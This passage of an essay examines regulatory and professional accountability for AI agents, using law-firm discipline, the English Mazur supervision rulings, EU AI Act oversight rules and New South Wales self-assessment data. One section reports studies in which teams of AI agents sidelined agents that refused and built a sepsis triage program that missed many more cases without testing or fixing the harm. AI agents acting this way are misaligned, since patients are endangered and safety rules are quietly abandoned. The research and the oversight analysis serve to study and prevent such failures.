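A company pays its fines with its shareholders' money, though they may not have known what the agent was doing. Schneyer gives both sides of this argument from the debate over corporate crime. If the authorities punish only the employee, shareholders may profit from the wrongdoing and have little reason to prevent it. In the debt-recovery company, the investor would benefit from the money saved by having one solicitor oversee 4,000 claims, while only the solicitor faced the consequences. Critics reply that shareholders who play no part in management cannot fairly be blamed and have no power to change the company.

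Schneyer argued that fines work best when owners and managers are somewhat distinct but the owners can still influence how the business runs. He thought law firms met this condition because their partners were directly involved in the work. The debt-recovery company probably does too, since an investor with 30 per cent of the shares can challenge the directors. A fine on a company with thousands of small shareholders is harder to justify on these grounds. It could still matter to the directors if it affected their pay or jobs, but that depends on how the company is run. Some critics therefore prefer penalties that change the company's management directly, such as a period of probation.

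### When everyone is responsible

A more serious worry is that if the company is held responsible, nobody in it may feel responsible. Schneyer saw this problem in law firms, where maintaining the ethical infrastructure was every partner's business "and sometimes, as a result, no one's". In June 2001, an American Bar Association commission dropped its own recommendation for law-firm discipline. According to Emanuel's *ABA Commission Rejects Law Firm Discipline*, the commission concluded that disciplinary rules worked best when aimed at the individual lawyer.

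Teams of AI agents can have a similar problem. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 business tasks. On average, the teams achieved more of the business goals but followed the rules for their behaviour less closely. In the consulting tasks, when some agents refused to take part in a proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on.

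In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why this happens. In their main experiment, AI agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. The researchers gave the task either to one agent or to a team of a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, typically running each arrangement about 30 times.

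With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for the two weaker models. The teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, or to try to fix the harm once they noticed it. In a statistical analysis of all the models, these three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. The analysis cannot prove that they caused it, but the explanation fits what the agents did, since each coder tended to stay within its own part of the job.

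The researchers then tried to close the gap. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not work, and neither did having the agents review each other's code. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 points over the ordinary team, although the effect was uneven on two of the models. Adding a written safety specification from the project manager increased the gain to 32 points, and only this combination worked reliably across the models. The specification alone added 15 points, but it did not make the agents test more or discover more harm.

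The results from other tasks were less clear. On a news recommendation task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and shared responsibility explained the differences less well. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on tasks designed to force a conflict between safety and business goals. Still, the experiment suggests that somebody has to decide how a team of agents divides its work, and the deployer is well placed to decide.

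The safety lead also shows that a company can be responsible as a whole and still give one person or agent a clear job. By 2011, Schneyer had reached a similar view about law firms. New York and New Jersey had made little effective use of their power to discipline firms, and he no longer thought discipline alone would improve firms' systems. He wanted each firm to name one or more lawyer-managers with "enhanced" responsibility for its ethical infrastructure, so regulators would know whom to approach first.

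The AI safety lead was clearly responsible for the safety of the whole system and had the power to fix the problems it found. Fear of punishment cannot explain its success, because it had no career to protect. A compliance officer at the debt-recovery company would likewise need the power to change the agent's settings. If she could only write memos to the engineer, the company could blame her for harm she had little power to prevent.

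### Controls have to come before the punishment

Because an AI agent has no job or reputation to lose, a fine on its deployer cannot deter the agent itself. DeBardeleben accepts that organisations should be liable, but argues that they must respond to that liability by setting up controls before the agent acts, because otherwise the consequences come only after the harm. The paper recommends that the process that proposes an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it.

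A 1978 American case shows the risk of trusting a firm to improve its controls instead of requiring it to. A judge found that the law firm Lord, Bissell & Brook had aided a securities fraud by keeping quiet about inflated earnings in a merger. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, wanted the court to order changes to the firm's internal procedures. The judge refused, confident that the firm would take appropriate steps voluntarily. It did not, according to Schneyer, and a later lawsuit over a similar matter ended in a $24 million settlement.

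A year later, the SEC itself took action against Keating, Muething & Klekamp, an Ohio firm. The firm had filed documents that left out important facts about its largest client's dealings with that client's principal owners. The lawyer who prepared the documents said he had not known these facts, although others at the firm had. The SEC focused on the firm's lack of procedures for sharing such information. In a settlement, the firm agreed to introduce new procedures and to take on no new securities work for two months while it did so. Schneyer presumed that this strengthened the firm's ethical infrastructure but gave no evidence of how well the procedures worked.

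The SRA could do something similar for the debt-recovery company by attaching a condition to its licence. The agent could draft a threat of court action, but a separate system would have to check the ledger before the letter went out.

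## Can an individual supervisor answer for an AI agent?

The debt-recovery company's licence does not by itself allow it to take a customer to court. English law also requires an authorised human to take responsibility for the claim, and since 2025 the courts have had to decide how much of the work that person can delegate. None of these cases involved an AI agent, but they are the best guide to what a supervising solicitor would have to do to answer for one.

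### The Mazur case

The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys sued Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart. Another firm, GBS, represented Charles Russell Speechlys, and a GBS employee, Mr Middleton, worked on the case although he had no personal right to conduct litigation. Mazur and Stuart objected. According to the High Court's judgment in *Julia Mazur Ors v Charles Russell Speechlys LLP* (2025), the reply was that GBS's authorisation as a firm covered its employees. The SRA had taken the same view in a December 2024 letter, which a judge had relied on.

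In September 2025, Mr Justice Sheldon rejected this argument in the High Court. He held that Middleton could not rely on his firm's authorisation, according to Mondaq's *High Court confirms that non authorised fee earners cannot conduct litigation*. The SRA had changed its position by then, and the appeal judges later agreed that its letter was wrong in law.

Sheldon also held that an unauthorised employee could support a solicitor conducting litigation but could not conduct it, even under the solicitor's supervision. An employee who did so committed a criminal offence and a contempt of court, unless they could show they did not know they were breaking the law. *Mazur & others v CILEX & others* (Miller and Nelson, 2026) describes the alarm this caused among legal executives and paralegals, many of whom had run cases under supervision for years. Miller and Nelson acted for CILEX, the legal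 executives' body, in its appeal.

In *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives* (2026), handed down on 31 March, the Court of Appeal ruled in favour of CILEX. The decision depended on the meaning of the statutory phrase "carry on the conduct of litigation". Sir Colin Birss interpreted "conduct of litigation" as the tasks, such as issuing a claim form, and "carry on" as directing, controlling and taking responsibility for those tasks. A clerk can therefore perform any of the tasks on a solicitor's behalf, and the solicitor still carries on the litigation. Birss traced this kind of delegation back to Victorian times and found no sign that Parliament meant to end it in 2007.

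The court also considered how closely the solicitor must supervise. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, first argued that a solicitor must approve every claim before a clerk issues it. The SRA conceded that this was unnecessary for some work, such as simple debt claims, if the firm had rigorous controls. Miller and Nelson thought this concession defeated the SRA's case. They reasoned that if a clerk can lawfully start a claim the solicitor has never seen, it must be because the solicitor is responsible for it anyway.

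The judges said that some work needs the solicitor's prior approval, but for routine work it may be enough for the solicitor to meet the clerk regularly and check a sample. The solicitor keeps formal responsibility for each step, along with the professional duties to act with independence and integrity, maintain proper standards, serve the client's best interests and respect the court.

Lady Justice Andrews agreed, but cautioned that the question in each case is whether the unauthorised person is "in truth acting on behalf of the authorised individual". If not, the unauthorised person commits an offence.

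The Court of Appeal's original judgment in Mazur allowed a solicitor to delegate work "provided" that she put suitable arrangements in place. The Law Society took this to mean that poor supervision could itself lead to a criminal conviction, and asked the court to confirm it. The court disagreed and amended its judgment in April, as Legal Futures' *CA clarifies Mazur ruling after Law Society application* reports. The revised wording makes those arrangements a matter of regulation, so a solicitor who supervises badly may face action by the Solicitors Regulation Authority, but her clerk does not commit a crime for that reason alone.

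### From clerks to software

Birss noted that the dispute was about what authorised individuals can delegate, not about firms as authorised bodies. It was also about delegation to people, so anything it implies for software is an inference.

The inference seems reasonable for routine debt claims. Clerks already issue these through the courts' IT systems without a solicitor approving each one. If an AI agent did the same under a solicitor's direction and control, it would be odd to say that the solicitor was no longer carrying on the litigation.

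The debt-recovery company would find Andrews's question harder to answer. Suppose the directors decide which customers the agent sues and the engineer controls its settings, while the solicitor's name goes on the claim forms. She would have formal responsibility but very little direction or control. Prosecutors could at least charge a human clerk for acting alone. An AI agent cannot commit an offence, so a court would have to decide whether the company or one of its directors was really conducting the litigation, a question *Mazur* does not settle.

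The ruling also covers only part of the agent's work. The parties broadly agreed that neither work done before a claim starts nor correspondence with the other side is likely to count as conducting litigation. So the company probably doesn't need an authorised individual to send a threatening letter, though it does need one to issue the claim. The SRA's rules on competent service and supervision still apply to such letters because the company is a licensed firm.

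The SRA rewrote its guidance, *Effective supervision*, in June 2026 to take account of the ruling. The guidance tells firms to consider how many people each supervisor can handle and how much of their work she should see. She might need some awareness of every file in high-risk work. A small sample may be enough for low-risk, standardised work, but it should include work that the person supervised did not ask her to check. For an AI agent, this would presumably mean choosing letters at random instead of reading only the ones it flags.

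Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* describes two case studies from the SRA's guidance. In one, a solicitor oversees paralegals and legal executives in a personal injury practice through set workflows, management data, regular meetings and quality checks. The SRA considers this arrangement potentially compliant. In the other, a solicitor with her own caseload supervises ten paralegals and reviews their work only every few months, and the SRA would not accept this. The guidance also allows firms to use AI to help with supervision as long as an authorised individual remains accountable for the process and the work.

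Some of the advice is hard to apply to an AI agent. The SRA expects supervision always to include some direct discussion between the supervisor and the person supervised. If a paralegal threatens a customer who has already paid, a solicitor can ask him why, explain what was wrong and reasonably expect him to remember. She can ask an agent the same question, but a sensible answer does not guarantee that it will behave differently in future.

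### Warnings about AI, and the Ayinde case

Solicitors have already got into trouble by trusting AI. The SRA received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Gazette. They include inaccurate citations, poor supervision and breaches of confidentiality, and some investigations are continuing. Senior judges made some of the reports, and some solicitors reported themselves. The total is small for a whole profession, but it includes only cases that someone noticed and reported.

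These reports led to the warning notice on AI that the SRA published in August 2026. A solicitor who puts an invented case before a court cannot defend herself by blaming the AI system. If a junior colleague's false citations reach the court because the solicitor did not adequately review or supervise the work, she may have broken the rules too.

The notice relies heavily on the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases in which lawyers had cited authorities that did not exist. In one, according to Legal IT Insider's *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI* (2025), a solicitor and a paralegal at Haringey Law Centre were bringing a claim against the council. The court referred the solicitor and the barrister in that case to their regulators, and considered contempt proceedings but did not start them.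 The judges said a referral is likely to be appropriate whenever a lawyer puts false citations before a court, whether or not AI produced them.

*Ayinde* is a strong example of individual accountability, though the focus on individuals may be partly because there was no licensed firm to pursue, as law centres do not need authorisation as bodies under the 2007 Act. The New Law Journal (2025) reports that the judges also told law firm partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone understood their duties when using AI. In future cases, the court will ask whether those leaders did so.

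Checking citations is also easier than supervising an agent. A lawyer who cites five cases can look up all five before filing and discover within minutes that one does not exist. It is fair to punish someone for skipping a check they could easily have done, but a debt agent may produce far more work than its supervisor could ever read.

### How much can one person check?

Suppose the agent sends 2,000 letters a day and the solicitor needs five minutes to check each one against the ledger and the customer's file. Checking them all would take about 167 hours, which is a full seven-hour day for 24 people doing nothing else. If she did it alone in a seven-hour day, she would have less than 13 seconds for each letter.

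She could instead read a sample. The table assumes that 1 per cent of the letters are wrong, that errors occur at random, and that she recognises every error she reads.

| Letters read each day | Time needed | Chance of finding at least one error | Faulty letters she never reads, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 18% | 19.8 of 20 |
| 100 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 63% | 19 of 20 |
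| 300 | 25 hours | 95% | 17 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 167 hours | Almost 100% | None |

The chance that all 100 letters are correct is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, which leaves a 63 per cent chance that at least one is faulty. So a solicitor who spends more than a full working day checking her sample will find nothing wrong more than one day in three, and an average of 19 faulty letters a day will go out unread. If she recognises only 60 per cent of the errors she reads, her chance of finding at least one falls to 45 per cent.

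Sampling works better over a longer period. After five days at 100 letters a day, she is almost certain to have found at least one error, and she can then look for the cause. But rarer faults take longer to find. Suppose the agent misreads payments by standing order, and this makes one letter in every 1,000 wrong. Her daily sample has about a 10 per cent chance of including one. Over 20 working days the chance rises to 86 per cent, but by then about 40 customers will have received a false demand.

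The solicitor can therefore use a sample to estimate roughly how reliable the agent is, but sampling can't protect most of the customers. To protect them, the company needs to check every letter, for example by automatically comparing it with the ledger. A clerk who writes 20 letters a day may also make mistakes in 1 per cent of them, but his supervisor could read all 20 in under two hours.

### Why people miss errors in front of them

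The supervisor is unlikely to recognise every error. People tend to rely too much on what an automated system tells them, which psychologists call automation bias. The research predates AI agents. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) cites 1997 work by Parasuraman and Riley on people who misjudge how far to rely on automation, and a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that people may accept an AI recommendation when checking it takes more effort than trusting it.

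The debt agent's letters seem likely to produce this behaviour. At least 99 in every 100 are fine, and they all look professional. After a few weeks of finding almost nothing wrong, the solicitor may start to skim. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) also argues that monitoring in general is hard to do well for long, because attention drifts and anomalies come to look familiar.

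Asking a supervisor to approve more of an AI agent's letters could make her oversight worse. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant requests for approval lead to fatigue and superficial consent. They would save human attention for steps that have serious consequences or are hard to reverse. At a debt-recovery company, she might approve each court claim but not each first reminder.

A supervisor may also be unable to see where an agent went wrong. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop at which 30 experts discussed the risks of agents. It points out that a supervisor may see only an agent's final output when the mistake happened several steps earlier, perhaps in a search or a call to another company's software. A letter demanding £800 can look correct even if the agent failed to load last week's payments, and the logs that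 would reveal this may belong to somebody else.

Developers do not always make it easy to find out what controls exist. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers, and recorded which features each one described clearly. Forty described how the agent used its tools, and 37 described how the system recorded what it did. Only six made clear at what point a person or a rule could stop the agent. Four made clear whether the system that checked the agent's work was independent of it, two explained how to recover from a mistake, and one explained how somebody affected could challenge the result. The sample was not representative, and some agents may have controls that the documents don't mention. But a solicitor who had to rely on documents like these would learn much less about how to stop an agent than about what it could do.

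None of these three papers tested reviewers directly. Baum and colleagues made a philosophical argument, Jenkins and colleagues collected expert opinion, and Shi and DiFranzo studied documents. The papers make a good case that reading an agent's output is an unreliable safeguard, but they do not show what share of errors a trained solicitor would miss.

If she misses one, she may still take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the person nearest an automated system can absorb the blame even if they had little control over what happened, which protects the system and the company behind it. The safety driver who pleaded guilty in the Uber case arguably fits this description, though a driver who isn't watching the road is also at fault.

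### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override its decisions and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output.

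Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that individual supervision will work for agents. It assumes that a person can follow what the agent is doing in real time and that someone can halt or reverse its actions. An emergency stop helps only if people know in advance what should trigger it. Reversing an action requires a safe state to go back to, which may not exist. For example, the debt-recovery company can withdraw a court claim, but it can't make a customer forget that it threatened her.

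Gardhouse and colleagues also find a gap between the developer's duties and the deployer's. The developer must build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The deployer must assign oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority, follow the instructions for use, and suspend the system if serious risks appear. But the Act does not clearly require the deployer to put complex oversight measures into practice. They think this leniency is strange because the deployer is closest to what the system does in the real world.

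Close oversight is also expensive, and it removes the reason to use an agent, which is that nobody has to watch it. If the debt-recovery company hired 24 people to read the agent's letters, it might do better to have them write the letters themselves.

These duties fall on the developer and the deployer. Article 14 places no separate duty on the person overseeing the system, so the Act relies on individual supervision without making the individual answer to the regulator for it. This is almost the reverse of *Mazur*, where the individual remains responsible and regulators and firms decide the details of supervision.

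The EU has delayed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others. Even then, the rules would cover the debt agent only if the company used it on customers in the EU for a task that the Act classes as high-risk. Judging customers' creditworthiness before offering instalments might qualify, but writing reminders probably would not.

### Why a named person should still answer

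Individual accountability still has a purpose. The arithmetic is a reason not to use the solicitor as a proofreader, but she can do other things that a company cannot easily do for itself.

A supervising solicitor has more to lose than some companies do. A company with only £200,000 can close when the claims arrive, but a solicitor who is struck off by the tribunal can't simply practise at another firm. Insurance can pay the claims against her firm, but it can't restore her right to practise. If she earns £60,000 a year and has 25 years left to work, she stands to lose £1.5 million in salary, before allowing for what she could earn in another job. The threat to her career may therefore be larger than any threat to the company.

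This only helps if she can do something about the agent. She can't approve spending £300,000 on a control, but she can refuse to take responsibility for the agent's court claims. After *Mazur*, whoever carries on the litigation must direct and control the work, so the company can't replace her with an engineer or rely on its own licence. If nobody else there has the right to conduct litigation, the claims must stop until the company finds somebody who does.

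A solicitor's professional duties make it easier for her to refuse to go along with an agent she thinks is unsafe. The directors may tell an engineer who objects that it is a business decision, but the solicitor can reply that she would be breaking the rules of her profession. She owes duties to the court that the directors cannot waive, including a duty to put forward only properly arguable claims. In its warning notice, the SRA asks in-house solicitors, who work for an organisation as its own lawyers, to consider whether their employer's plans for AI conflict with their duties. The same conflict can arise in a law firm that depends on one agent for most of its revenue.

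The directors might respond by replacing the solicitor with someone more obliging. This is a real weakness, especially in a small company where she depends on her salary and the directors know it. But her successor would take on the same risk and would have good reason to ask why she left. Her duty to report serious breaches to the SRA also makes it harder to replace her quietly.

Her veto is stronger over court claims than over letters before a claim. Those letters are probably not reserved work, so the directors could try to keep her away from them. An experienced lawyer must supervise a licensed firm's work, which limits how far the directors can go, but that lawyer need not be the person who signs the claims.

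Professional judgement is another reason to want a person in charge. Suppose a customer refuses to pay for a staircase because it is dangerous, and mentions that her husband has just died. The agent may have no rule that covers both facts. A solicitor would see that the customer may have a defence, and that sending the standard threat of legal action would be cruel as well as unwise.

Baum and colleagues explain why this kind of judgement is hard to delegate. Managers can give people broad instructions because training, experience and conversation teach staff what the instructions are for. Managers can't assume an agent has learned this, so someone has to spell it out in advance. Baum and colleagues therefore propose "anticipatory oversight". Before the agent starts, the person in charge sets its rules and values and decides when it must stop and ask for help. Afterwards, she inspects what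 it did and revises the rules.

The solicitor might forbid the debt agent to make any threat until the day's payments have been loaded. She might also require it to pass on to her every disputed bill and every mention of illness or bereavement, and then read a random sample to check whether the rules work. If 40 of the day's 2,000 letters met one of these conditions, she could spend ten minutes on each and finish in less than seven hours, which is a better use of her time than spending 13 seconds on every letter. This approach still depends on the agent recognising disputes, and Baum and colleagues acknowledge the danger of an illusion of control.

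They also argue that whoever sets the rules should have to answer for the results, even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. By "answer for" they mean a moral duty to explain, which is different from legal liability or punishment. The customer who received the false threat might value an explanation. A company can send her £100 and a standard apology, but a named solicitor would have to find out what happened and tell her.

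Whether it is fair to go further and punish the solicitor depends on how much control she had. Jenkins and colleagues list four requirements for effective oversight: the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for what to do next. At the debt-recovery company, the directors control almost all of these. They decide whether she can change the agent's settings, see its logs and switch it off, and how many hours she gets for supervising it.

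If they give her these things, it seems right for her to answer for bad rules, warnings she ignored and claims she let through. It would be much harder to justify disciplining her for one faulty letter out of 2,000 when she had time to read only 100. The SRA already expects solicitors to record why they chose their supervision arrangements, and she would be wise to also record what she asked the directors for. If they won't let her stop the agent, she should probably refuse to put her name to its claims.

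## Does making firms check their own systems reduce complaints?

If a solicitor can't read every letter the debt agent sends, most customers depend on the company's own checks. A regulator can't read them all either, but it can require the company to examine those checks and report the results. New South Wales began requiring this of incorporated law firms in 2004. Complaints fell sharply, though it is still unclear how much of the fall came from better systems.

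### Ten areas and a form

In 2003 Steve Mark, the state's Legal Services Commissioner, invited 35 people to spend three days working out what firms had to do to meet the 2001 law's requirement for appropriate management systems. According to Fortney and Gordon, the group included practitioners, government lawyers, teachers and the profession's insurer. They started with a list of what clients complained about, and rejected detailed rules because a system that suited a large firm might be useless to a small one. The Commissioner's office and others in the profession later turned the list into ten areas that every firm's systems had to cover. The right-hand column of the table applies these areas to the debt-recovery company.

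| Area | What the firm's systems had to provide for | A question for the debt-recovery company |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Competent work | Does the agent calculate interest correctly? |
| Communication | Effective, timely and courteous communication | Are its letters accurate and civil? |
| Delay | Timely review, delivery and follow-up | How long do disputed bills wait for an answer? |
| File transfers | Prompt handover of documents and files | Can a client who leaves take its records? |
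| Costs and billing | A shared understanding of the terms, and proper bills | Does the joiner know what each recovery will cost? |
| Conflicts of interest | Early detection and resolution | Could the agent pursue one client on behalf of another? |
| Records | Protection against loss | Does the company keep the agent's logs? |
| Undertakings | Keeping formal promises and obeying official orders | Who tracks what the agent has promised? |
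| Supervision | Quality control over everyone's work | How many letters does somebody check? |
| Trust accounts | Proper accounting for clients' money | Does each payment reach the right client? |

After a firm incorporated, the Commissioner's office sent the firm's legal practitioner director a self-assessment form to return within three months. For each area, the form gave an objective, some points to consider and examples of suitable procedures, which firms did not have to adopt. The director then rated the firm's compliance.

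If the director rated the firm as compliant, the office wrote back that the firm didn't need to do anything more. If not, staff sent advice and asked the director to confirm later that the firm had fixed the problem or to report on its progress. In 2004 the office sent the form to all 284 incorporated practices, and 276 returned it.

Mark's office described this approach as "education towards compliance". The office took good ratings largely on trust, so a careless director could rate the firm well without checking any files. However, the office and the Law Society could audit a firm, and directors were reminded of this in the letter that came with the form. The office used each firm's ratings, complaint history and record on other rules to decide which firms needed a closer look.

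### What happened to complaints

Parker and colleagues tested two predictions about the scheme by comparing complaints to the Commissioner with the forms that firms had returned. The optimistic prediction was that the scheme would strengthen what Schneyer called a firm's ethical infrastructure, and the pessimistic one was that box-ticking would replace professional judgement.

Of the 620 incorporated practices in the sample, 62 per cent rated themselves compliant in all ten areas on their first attempt, and about half of the rest did so within another three months. Firms rated themselves highest on handling client money and lowest on communication and supervision.

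After a firm first assessed itself, its complaint rate fell by two-thirds on average. The rate for these firms was also a third of the rate for unincorporated practices, which did not have to complete the self-assessment form. Both differences were statistically significant.

Parker and colleagues also found that firms that rated their own systems highly did not receive noticeably fewer complaints than firms that gave themselves lower ratings. This casts some doubt on the idea that the systems caused the improvement, because if they had, firms with better systems should have received fewer complaints.

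Two of the three authors had an interest in the result. Mark was the Commissioner who had set up the scheme, and Gordon worked in his office. Mark told Lawyers Weekly that the duty to have management systems was part of the reason incorporated practices received few complaints. Parker was an academic at the University of Melbourne, which funded the research with a small grant. The three called their evaluation preliminary, and they reported the finding about ratings prominently even though it did not make the regulator look good. That is somewhat reassuring, but an independent team would have been freer to look for unwelcome explanations.

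### Did firms learn from the exercise?

Parker and colleagues' explanation is that firms learned from assessing themselves and made changes as a result. This could account for both findings. Suppose a director realises while completing the form that nobody tells clients when their costs rise. She rates the firm as non-compliant and introduces a monthly update. Another director notices the same gap at his firm, fixes it before returning the form and rates the firm as compliant. Both firms should now receive fewer complaints, although they gave themselves different ratings.

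Fortney and Gordon's 2012 survey supports this explanation. They approached 356 directors of incorporated practices with at least two solicitors, and 141 (39.6 per cent) completed the questionnaire. When their firms first went through the process, 84 per cent reviewed their policies or procedures, 71 per cent revised them or other systems, and 47 per cent adopted new ones. Sixty-two per cent of the directors agreed that the process was a learning exercise that had helped them improve client service, while 15 per cent disagreed. Only 16 per cent thought the process unnecessary because firms assessed themselves anyway.

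The survey relies on directors' own accounts of what they did, and the regulator introduced it to them. Fortney, an American law professor, ran it without pay, and the regulator did not know which firms took part. But directors who took the process seriously may have been more willing to answer.

Twelve per cent called it meaningless box-ticking, 19 per cent called it a waste of time, and about the same share said it did not reflect what firms actually did.

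That last answer suggests another reason why ratings might not predict complaints: many of the ratings may have been wrong. Two firms might each forget to give cost estimates in one case out of ten. One director assumes all is well and gives the firm full marks. The other reads 50 files, finds five without an estimate and marks the firm down. The more careful director gives the lower rating, and that director's firm is also more likely to improve. If this happened often, ratings would be a poor measure of firms' systems, and the systems could still have a large effect on complaints.

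Fortney and Gordon summarise an earlier study that did find a link between ratings and complaints. In 2006 Miller and Ward of the Centre for Applied Philosophy and Public Ethics examined the records of 200 incorporated practices, and firms reporting high compliance tended to have fewer complaints. Parker and colleagues studied more than three times as many firms, so their result probably deserves more weight. But the disagreement leaves open whether ratings are related to complaints.

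### Could complaints have fallen anyway?

Complaints against a firm vary from year to year, so a firm with six complaints one year and two the next may have had a bad year followed by a normal one. This effect is called regression to the mean. If the regulator had sent the form to firms because they had many complaints, their complaints would probably have fallen even if every director had ignored it. Regression to the mean would also explain why ratings made no difference.

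But the regulator sent the form to firms because they had incorporated. Regression to the mean could have produced a large fall only if many firms had incorporated soon after an unusually bad year, perhaps to limit their owners' liability. That may have happened at some firms, but it seems unlikely to explain a fall of two-thirds across hundreds of them.

Selection is a more serious problem for the comparison with unincorporated practices. Firms chose whether to incorporate, and those that did may have been better run to begin with. In Fortney and Gordon's survey, 70 per cent of directors said their firms had systems for keeping lawyers within the rules before incorporating.

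The complaint figures give some reason to doubt that selection explains everything. Suppose unincorporated practices received 90 complaints a year for every 1,000 lawyers. The firms that had assessed themselves would then have received 30. If that was a third of their own earlier rate, they started at about 90, much like everyone else. This check is rough because the two comparisons may not cover the same years. Parker and colleagues also concluded from their statistical analysis that neither incorporation nor other differences between the firms could explain the fall. But the analysis could account only for recorded differences, which did not include how conscientious each director was.

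The neighbouring state of Victoria gives more cause for doubt. Its incorporated practices also had to maintain appropriate management systems, but their lawyers were more likely to face complaints than those in traditional firms. Sklar, Taouk and colleagues, in *Characteristics of Lawyers Who Are Subject to Complaints and Misconduct Findings*, studied 20,090 lawyers and 15,887 complaints from 2005 to 2015. Lawyers in incorporated practices had 37 per cent higher odds of facing a complaint in a given year, after allowing for age, sex, location, authority to handle client money and practice size. The results were similar for complaints that led to a finding of misconduct.

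Sklar and colleagues suggest that directors of a company may take less care than partners because they have less of their own money at risk. Other explanations are possible, since the researchers did not know each lawyer's working hours or field of law. They also did not compare firms before and after a self-assessment, so their results don't contradict the fall in complaints in New South Wales. But the results suggest that a legal duty to have good systems is not enough to keep complaints low. If the New South Wales scheme worked, the self-assessment form and the regulator's follow-up may have mattered more than the duty.

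The size of the firms doesn't obviously explain the low complaint rate in New South Wales. In CLMR's *The Oxford Project*, an opinion piece, the regulator counted more than 1,200 incorporated practices, about 30 per cent of all practices in the state. Most were sole practitioners or small firms. *Evaluating the Next Generation of Law Firm* gives a similar description of incorporated practices across Australia. In Victoria, the odds of a complaint were more than three times as high for lawyers in practices of up to ten lawyers as for those in practices of over 100. If New South Wales was similar, so many small firms should have raised the complaint rate.

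### What complaints can miss

Even if self-assessment did cause complaints to fall, the firms' legal work may not have improved as much. Clients notice unreturned calls and bills that are twice the estimate, but they may never discover that the firm missed a good argument or misled the court. Parker and colleagues acknowledged that complaints reveal more about client service than about duties such as those owed to the court.

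The ten areas came from a list of common complaints, so the scheme concentrated on the problems most likely to appear in complaint figures. Directors in Fortney and Gordon's survey noticed this emphasis when they rated the scheme's effect on parts of their practice from 1 (no impact) to 3 (high impact). Firm management averaged 2.47 and risk management 2.38, but ethical conduct averaged only 1.85. Client satisfaction averaged 1.73, which is surprisingly low for a scheme said to have cut complaints by two-thirds.

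Many complaints also have little substance. In the year to June 2024, the New South Wales Commissioner received 2,960 complaints. As in earlier years, the office closed about 44 per cent of complaints as misconceived, lacking in substance or needing no further investigation, according to the Office of the NSW Legal Services Commissioner's *Annual Report 2023–2024*. A firm could prevent some of these complaints by explaining its work better, without changing the work itself. Clients would still benefit, but a regulator relying on complaint figures might think the firm had become more competent.

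### What became of the requirement

The Legal Profession Uniform Law took effect in New South Wales and Victoria on 1 July 2015. According to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, it left no law practice with a positive duty to implement appropriate management systems. Instead, the principals of every practice must take reasonable steps to ensure that its lawyers meet their obligations. The change put traditional partnerships under the same duty as companies, but it removed the requirement that had led to the self-assessment form.

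A later Commissioner explained in LSJ that his office still uses the ten areas, in a questionnaire it usually sends a firm before an audit. The office can now audit a firm only if it has reasonable grounds, based on the conduct or complaint history of the firm or someone in it. Most audits take about two days and include interviews and a review of selected files, according to the Office of the NSW Legal Services Commissioner's *Compliance Audits*. The Commissioner can then order the firm to improve its systems and report on how they are working. A principal may not see the questionnaire until something has gone wrong, rather than having to consider the ten areas soon after the firm incorporates, as directors once did.

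The Commissioner also scaled back audit visits to firms in 2023–24 because staff were busy with complaints and senior posts were vacant.

Complaints rose after firms stopped assessing themselves in 2015, but the rise is very weak evidence that self-assessment had kept them down. They increased by more than 7 per cent in the first year, to 2,709, according to the Office of the Legal Services Commissioner's *Annual Report 2015-2016*. However, the new law also changed who could make certain complaints and how the office classified them. The total also includes complaints about unincorporated practices, which had never had to complete the self-assessment form.

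Queensland still requires firms to assess themselves, but its questionnaire now covers only communication, costs and supervision. According to the Legal Services Commission's *Compliance and audits*, the state regulator sends the questionnaire to each new incorporated practice six months after the practice gives notice that it will practise. If the answers reveal problems, the regulator checks the firm's progress after 12 months. It reserves full audits for cases such as a reasonable suspicion that a firm is falling short. The shorter list seems sensible, since firms in New South Wales had rated themselves lowest on communication and supervision.

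The Queensland Law Society's *Appropriate Management Systems Framework* (2024) says firms need not write down every process if they can demonstrate it another way. It recommends frequent, random file reviews and warns that an open-door policy is rarely enough to supervise staff. A director who waits for staff to report problems will miss the ones they haven't noticed.

Gifford (2018), in *Office of Bar Counsel*, reported that Colorado, Illinois and several Canadian provinces were also working to introduce proactive management-based regulation, the usual American name for this approach. Ontario's regulator consulted lawyers on it in January 2016. According to the Ontario Bar Association, a task force there reasoned that most complaints about lawyers concern how they manage their practices. This is a good reason to expect self-assessment to reduce complaints, but the plans themselves are not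 evidence that it does.

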